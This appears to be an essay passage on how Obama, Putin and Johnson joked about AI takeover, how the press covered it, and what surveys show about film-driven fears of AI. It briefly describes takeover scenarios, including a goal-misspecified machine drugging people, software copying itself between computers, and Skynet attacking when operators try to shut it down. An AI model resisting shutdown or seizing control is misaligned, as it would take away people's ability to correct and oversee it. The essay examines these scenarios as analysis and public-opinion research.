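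Arguments like Volozh's and Johnson's rely on base rates, meaning how often something happens in a whole class of similar cases. Laplace's rule is an old formula for estimating a probability when the record is the only evidence. If 100 kinds of machine have come into use and none has taken power from people, the rule puts the chance that the next kind will do so at 1 in 102, or about 1%. The record is therefore a good reason to start with a low estimate, but not with zero. A 1% chance of disaster is still high enough to investigate, as a government would if it heard that a dam had a 1% chance of flooding a city.

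The historical record is less reassuring than it looks, for two reasons. First, the rate of takeover depends on which cases count as similar. Among machines, it is zero out of a large number. For encounters between a more capable group and a less capable one, the history of European colonies suggests a much higher rate, though people are not software and that comparison has faults of its own. Second, the record couldn't have contained a counterexample, because if machines had taken over in an earlier century, no prime minister would have been at the UN to cite the past as reassurance.

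Johnson argued from past alarms about technology, whereas Volozh had argued from past machines. Even if many people in 1829 did fear what the Rocket's speed would do to the human body, the locomotive is an odd example, because it ran over William Huskisson, a member of parliament and former cabinet minister, at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in September 1830. He died that evening. The fear about speed was wrong, but the locomotive was dangerous in a way that few of the guests had thought about. Railways became safe through better brakes, signals and, from 1840, government inspectors.

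The fear of speed was also easy to test. Somebody could ride on the train, and if he felt ill the driver could slow down. People learned to live with most inventions by trying them, getting hurt and making repairs. The takeover argument concerns a case where the first serious failure might make repair impossible. That claim may be wrong, but examples of machines that people managed to repair can't refute it.

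False alarms and true ones are both easy to list. A British factory inspector reported on the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain did not ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999. A speaker could use that example to argue that governments should believe every warning, but it doesn't show how often warnings turn out to be right. Finding that base rate would require counting all the alarms, including the unremarkable ones, and Johnson gave only two examples, the Rocket and the opponents of vaccination.

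Johnson had also undermined the comparison earlier by saying that people controlled the steam engine but might not control the tools of the digital age. If that was right, the steam engine was a poor guide to AI.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 came closer to using a base rate properly. They knew about excavators and locomotives, and they were hopeful on the whole. Their median answers gave a 45% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be good or extremely good for humanity in the long run, and a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. In the survey of late 2024, according to Portfolio, the median for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, twice the figure of a year earlier. Nobody can check these opinions against a record, because nothing like this has ever happened, but they are about AI in particular,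 unlike the examples of the excavator and the Rocket.

Johnson needed direct evidence about machine takeover, like the kind he cited for vaccines when he said their opponents refused to accept the evidence that they had eradicated smallpox. People's past worries about trains don't show whether machines will take over.

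## What did the jokes and film images do to the subject?

Obama, Putin and Johnson all used a comic tone in their best-known remarks about machine takeover. The tone affected how the conversation continued and what journalists wrote, and may have affected how seriously people took the danger.

### What each joke did

Obama mentioned *The Matrix* early in his WIRED interview to explain general AI, which was sensible because most readers knew the film. Later, just after Ito said that people could monitor the breakthroughs, Obama closed the topic with a joke about the power cord. Asking what would happen if nobody noticed the breakthroughs in time would then have sounded humourless.

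In the excerpt that the Future of Humanity Institute reprinted, the conversation moves on at once, and Obama answers the next question at length without joking. The change of subject may look more abrupt in print than it was in person. *Artificial Intelligence needs to embed human values and relationships* (Madanapalle, 2016) notes that WIRED's website carried a condensed version of the interview, so an editor may have cut something in between.

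Putin's joke tested his host, Arkady Volozh. Putin visited Yandex two days before its 20th anniversary, according to The Moscow Times. While Volozh was explaining the potential of AI, Putin asked him when it would eat us. Volozh could hardly contradict his guest and probably had no answer prepared. Unlike Obama's joke, Putin's required a reply, and Putin found fault with the one he got before letting Volozh continue his presentation.

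Johnson greeted the delegates as a "faithful late night audience". He finished after 10 pm, more than 12 hours into the day's speeches, according to the Associated Press report in Egypt Independent's *Johnson*. He kept the tired audience listening by repeatedly pairing a sensible hope with a grotesque fear, such as robot carers with terminators. This works well late at night because listeners wait for the next silly part, but it meant that the danger was always presented as something silly.

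Johnson also said the terminators would be "sent back from the future". Time travel is the least believable part of the films, and including it made the danger sound impossible before his audience had considered it.

### What journalists did with the jokes

Reporters differed on how seriously to take these remarks. IBTimes UK wrote that Putin had "expressed fears" about AI, while Big Think saw ambivalence. TASS's milder English report kept little of the joke and omitted Putin's retort that excavators don't think. Its readers would have thought he had asked a sensible question about automation.

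Several outlets presented Obama's interview as good news. Crosbie, in *Obama Reassures USA*, told readers they were a long way from computers drugging them. Jezebel's *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life* took his remark about the power cord almost literally, writing that the president "advises" having somebody near it. Neither article mentioned his suggestion about benchmarks, the most practical thing he said about general AI.

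Some of the film imagery came from the journalists. Obama didn't mention robots when he discussed takeover with Dadich and Ito, but one headline said he had told people not to worry about killer robots. Crosbie added Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, and found it reassuring and a little worrying that the president was thinking about such a takeover.

Other outlets led their coverage of the interview with subjects other than robots. Madanapalle's headline was about human values, though the line beneath it read "we might have general AI soon", nearly the opposite of what Obama had said. Boston Magazine's *President Obama Sat Down with MIT's Joi Ito for Wired* began its list of highlights with Ito's view that many thinkers at MIT may be on the autism spectrum.

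Johnson's jokes dominated the coverage of his speech. Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported "laughs and baffled looks from delegates" and said he had struck a light tone on a serious subject. Dawn, in Pakistan, and Arab News both ran the AFP story, *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019), under the same headline, in which Johnson "bemuses". AP called the speech a "caffeinated screed". The technology site Gizmodo called it bizarre and wondered whether he wanted to distract people from his troubles at home or was sincerely worried about "time travelling deathbots".

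If he did hope to distract these reporters, it did not work. All three accounts mentioned that his suspension of Parliament had been unlawful, and both agencies noted that he had not addressed the ruling.

Johnson's proposals for governing technology did reach the press, but in pieces:

- **Common global principles:** AFP reported these, as a set of guidelines.
- **Values by design:** AP quoted the phrase. AFP said more loosely that technologies should be designed ethically.
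- **A louder voice in standards bodies:** only AP included this.
- **The London summit:** AFP and Gizmodo both mentioned it, though Gizmodo did not say what the summit was for.
- **Ethical judgements that everyone can see:** none of the three reported this.

Each of the three accounts therefore covered at most about half of the programme, but all of them included the terminators and the chickens. AFP also put the summit near the end of its story, and editors short of space usually cut agency reports from the bottom.

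A sober speech might not have done better. Newspapers far from London seldom print a prime minister's views on technical standards, and the court ruling was the obvious alternative headline that day. The line about chickens may be the only reason readers in Karachi heard about the summit. The jokes seem to have drawn attention to the speech, though mostly to the jokes themselves.

### How well do the images fit the argument?

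Johnson's terminators fit the takeover argument worst, because they are built to kill people, while the argument assumes only a badly chosen goal. They also have bodies, so people can reply that nobody is building such robots. But a program that moves money and copies itself between computers could be dangerous without a body.

Obama's image of computers that drug people "to keep us fat and happy" is a good example of a badly specified goal if we leave out the step in which the computers decide that people are useless. A machine told to keep people happy might well drug them because that is the easiest way to do it.

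Putin's verb, "eat," also fits surprisingly well. An animal does not have to hate what it eats, and Bostrom's machine that turns the Earth into computing hardware would similarly use people as material without needing to hate them.

The *Terminator* films include the missing step too. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet attacks after its operators panic and try to pull the plug. The robot became the famous part of the story, and few people who mention the films bring up the attempted shutdown. Obama's joke about the power cord overlooks the same danger, although millions of people had seen it in the cinema 25 years earlier.

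*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, published in 2018 by the Royal Society with a Cambridge research centre, gave practical reasons for how films portray AI: films need bodies on the screen, and stories need conflict. It also reported that many British news outlets favoured images of the Terminator when they discussed AI safety. The paper drew on four workshops in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 experts, including scientists, film scholars, journalists and politicians. The organisers said it was not a systematic review, so its findings are best read as informed opinion.

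The experts worried mainly that false fears would draw attention away from present problems such as bias and privacy, and could lead to bad regulation. They thought politicians might respond to frightening stories because voters did, or because the stories had influenced the politicians themselves. But some participants in the workshop on earlier technologies said fear had done some good, because the terrifying image of nuclear power had helped to make people in the industry build safety into their work early on.

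The same images do not have the same effect everywhere. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the press release for the report, contrasted the Terminator with Doraemon, a friendly robot cat from Japanese fiction. Johnson was addressing delegates from all over the world, some of whom had probably grown up with Doraemon.

### Do films make people afraid of AI?

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested part of this question in a survey experiment published in 2018 and summarised by Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the film questions first, so they already had killer robots in mind when they gave an opinion. The researchers also tested whether calling the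 weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

Neither the label nor the film questions had a significant effect on the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the most devoted viewers were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first.

The experiment is good evidence against a large effect but could easily have missed a small one. If half of all people oppose the weapons and each group has 500 people, chance alone can produce a gap of about six percentage points. The result for heavy viewers is also hard to interpret, because the researchers controlled only who saw the film questions first, and people who have spent years watching science fiction may differ from others in many ways.

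Carpenter had argued earlier that people fear killer robots because the robots are scary, whatever anyone calls them, though she thought the label affected media coverage, which matches what happened to Johnson. Michael Horowitz, who studies military technology, agreed with much of this in Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), but he found that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. These results suggest that a leader could change more minds by giving people a reason than by using a frightening name.

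In Britain, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), surveyed 1,078 people from an online panel and weighted the answers to represent the country. They asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25% mentioned robots and 42% gave a plausible definition. The researchers then showed people eight hopes and fears about AI. Two of the fears are the most relevant here:

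| | "Computers … more powerful than us" | Over-reliance on machines that replace people |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of it | 44% | 55% |
| Concerned | 45% | 51% |
| Excited | 7% | 8% |
| Thought it likely | 30% | 35% |
| Thought it unlikely | 16% | 12% |

By the year of Johnson's speech, nearly half of those asked already knew the idea he was joking about. More of them thought it likely than unlikely, though most were somewhere in the middle. The wording was also rather mild. Computers could become "more powerful than us" without rebelling, so someone thinking of chess might reasonably have agreed.

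The survey gives little sign that films caused the worry. Only 14 people mentioned fiction when they described AI, and two of them named *The Terminator*. Tabloid newspapers often ran Terminator pictures, so Cave and colleagues were surprised that people in lower social grades had heard less often about computers becoming more powerful than us (39%, against 47% in higher grades). But people do not always know where they got an idea, and few would list their sources in a one-line description for a friend.

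For *Envisioning AI futures*, published in July 2026, Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest for 30 to 60 minutes each, half of them before ChatGPT's release and half after. None was studying a technical subject. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had referred to it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

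The interviewers had asked the students to imagine very good and very bad futures, which naturally brings films to mind. The sample is also small and unrepresentative, but long interviews can reveal habits of thought that a survey misses.

In the later interviews, students relied more on their own experience of AI and less on films. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* found that the British public was becoming more pessimistic about AI's effect on society as more people used it, and that "scary" was still a common word for it. If films had been the main cause of fear, one might expect familiarity with AI to have reduced it. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reported a King's College London survey in which two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. Those respondents worried a good deal about jobs, which are not what the machines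 threaten in the Terminator films.

### Easy to mention, easy to dismiss

Film images help people talk about a strange risk. About a third of the Budapest students used a film title as shorthand, and one answered a question about the worst future with "Like the Matrix!" A leader with 15 seconds to speak can do the same, and the audience will know roughly what he means. In an experiment by the psychologist Appel and his co-authors, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of humanoids afterwards than people who watched a different film. This supports the idea that fiction can make an unfamiliar technology easier to grasp, though a two-hour film gives people much more exposure than one line in a speech.

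The students also showed how the same images make a risk easy to dismiss. Most thought that the films exaggerated a real danger, and they typically placed the bad outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble a film plot. They did not measure how often this happens, but it is plausible. Obama, too, mentioned *The Matrix* and then immediately said that general AI was a long way off. His science advisers' estimates supported him, while the students mostly had a feeling that such things belong to the distant future.

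None of these researchers studied a leader's speech, and there seems to be no published experiment on jokes about AI risk. Unlike a film, a president has advisers and can act, so when he laughs at a danger, listeners may reasonably conclude that he has looked into it and is not worried. His joke could reassure people far more than a film frightens them, or it could have no effect on people who distrust him.

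Researchers could settle part of this with an experiment. They could give one group Johnson's passage as he spoke it and another group a version that replaces the terminators with machines that people cannot correct. They could ask both groups how serious the danger is and, a week later, what they remember. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points.

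A survey of the public would not show whether a joke changed what a government did, because few people write policy and the survey does not reach them. Carpenter used a more suitable method in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*. She interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and observed their main events, because scholars had rarely used such evidence to study how popular culture affects policy.

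Britain's 2021 AI strategy defended general AI against the charge of being a fringe worry, so the officials who wrote it presumably expected some readers to find the subject silly. They would be good people to interview, since they might remember whether they expected this because of the films, the prime minister's remarks about terminators, or decades of failed predictions about AI.
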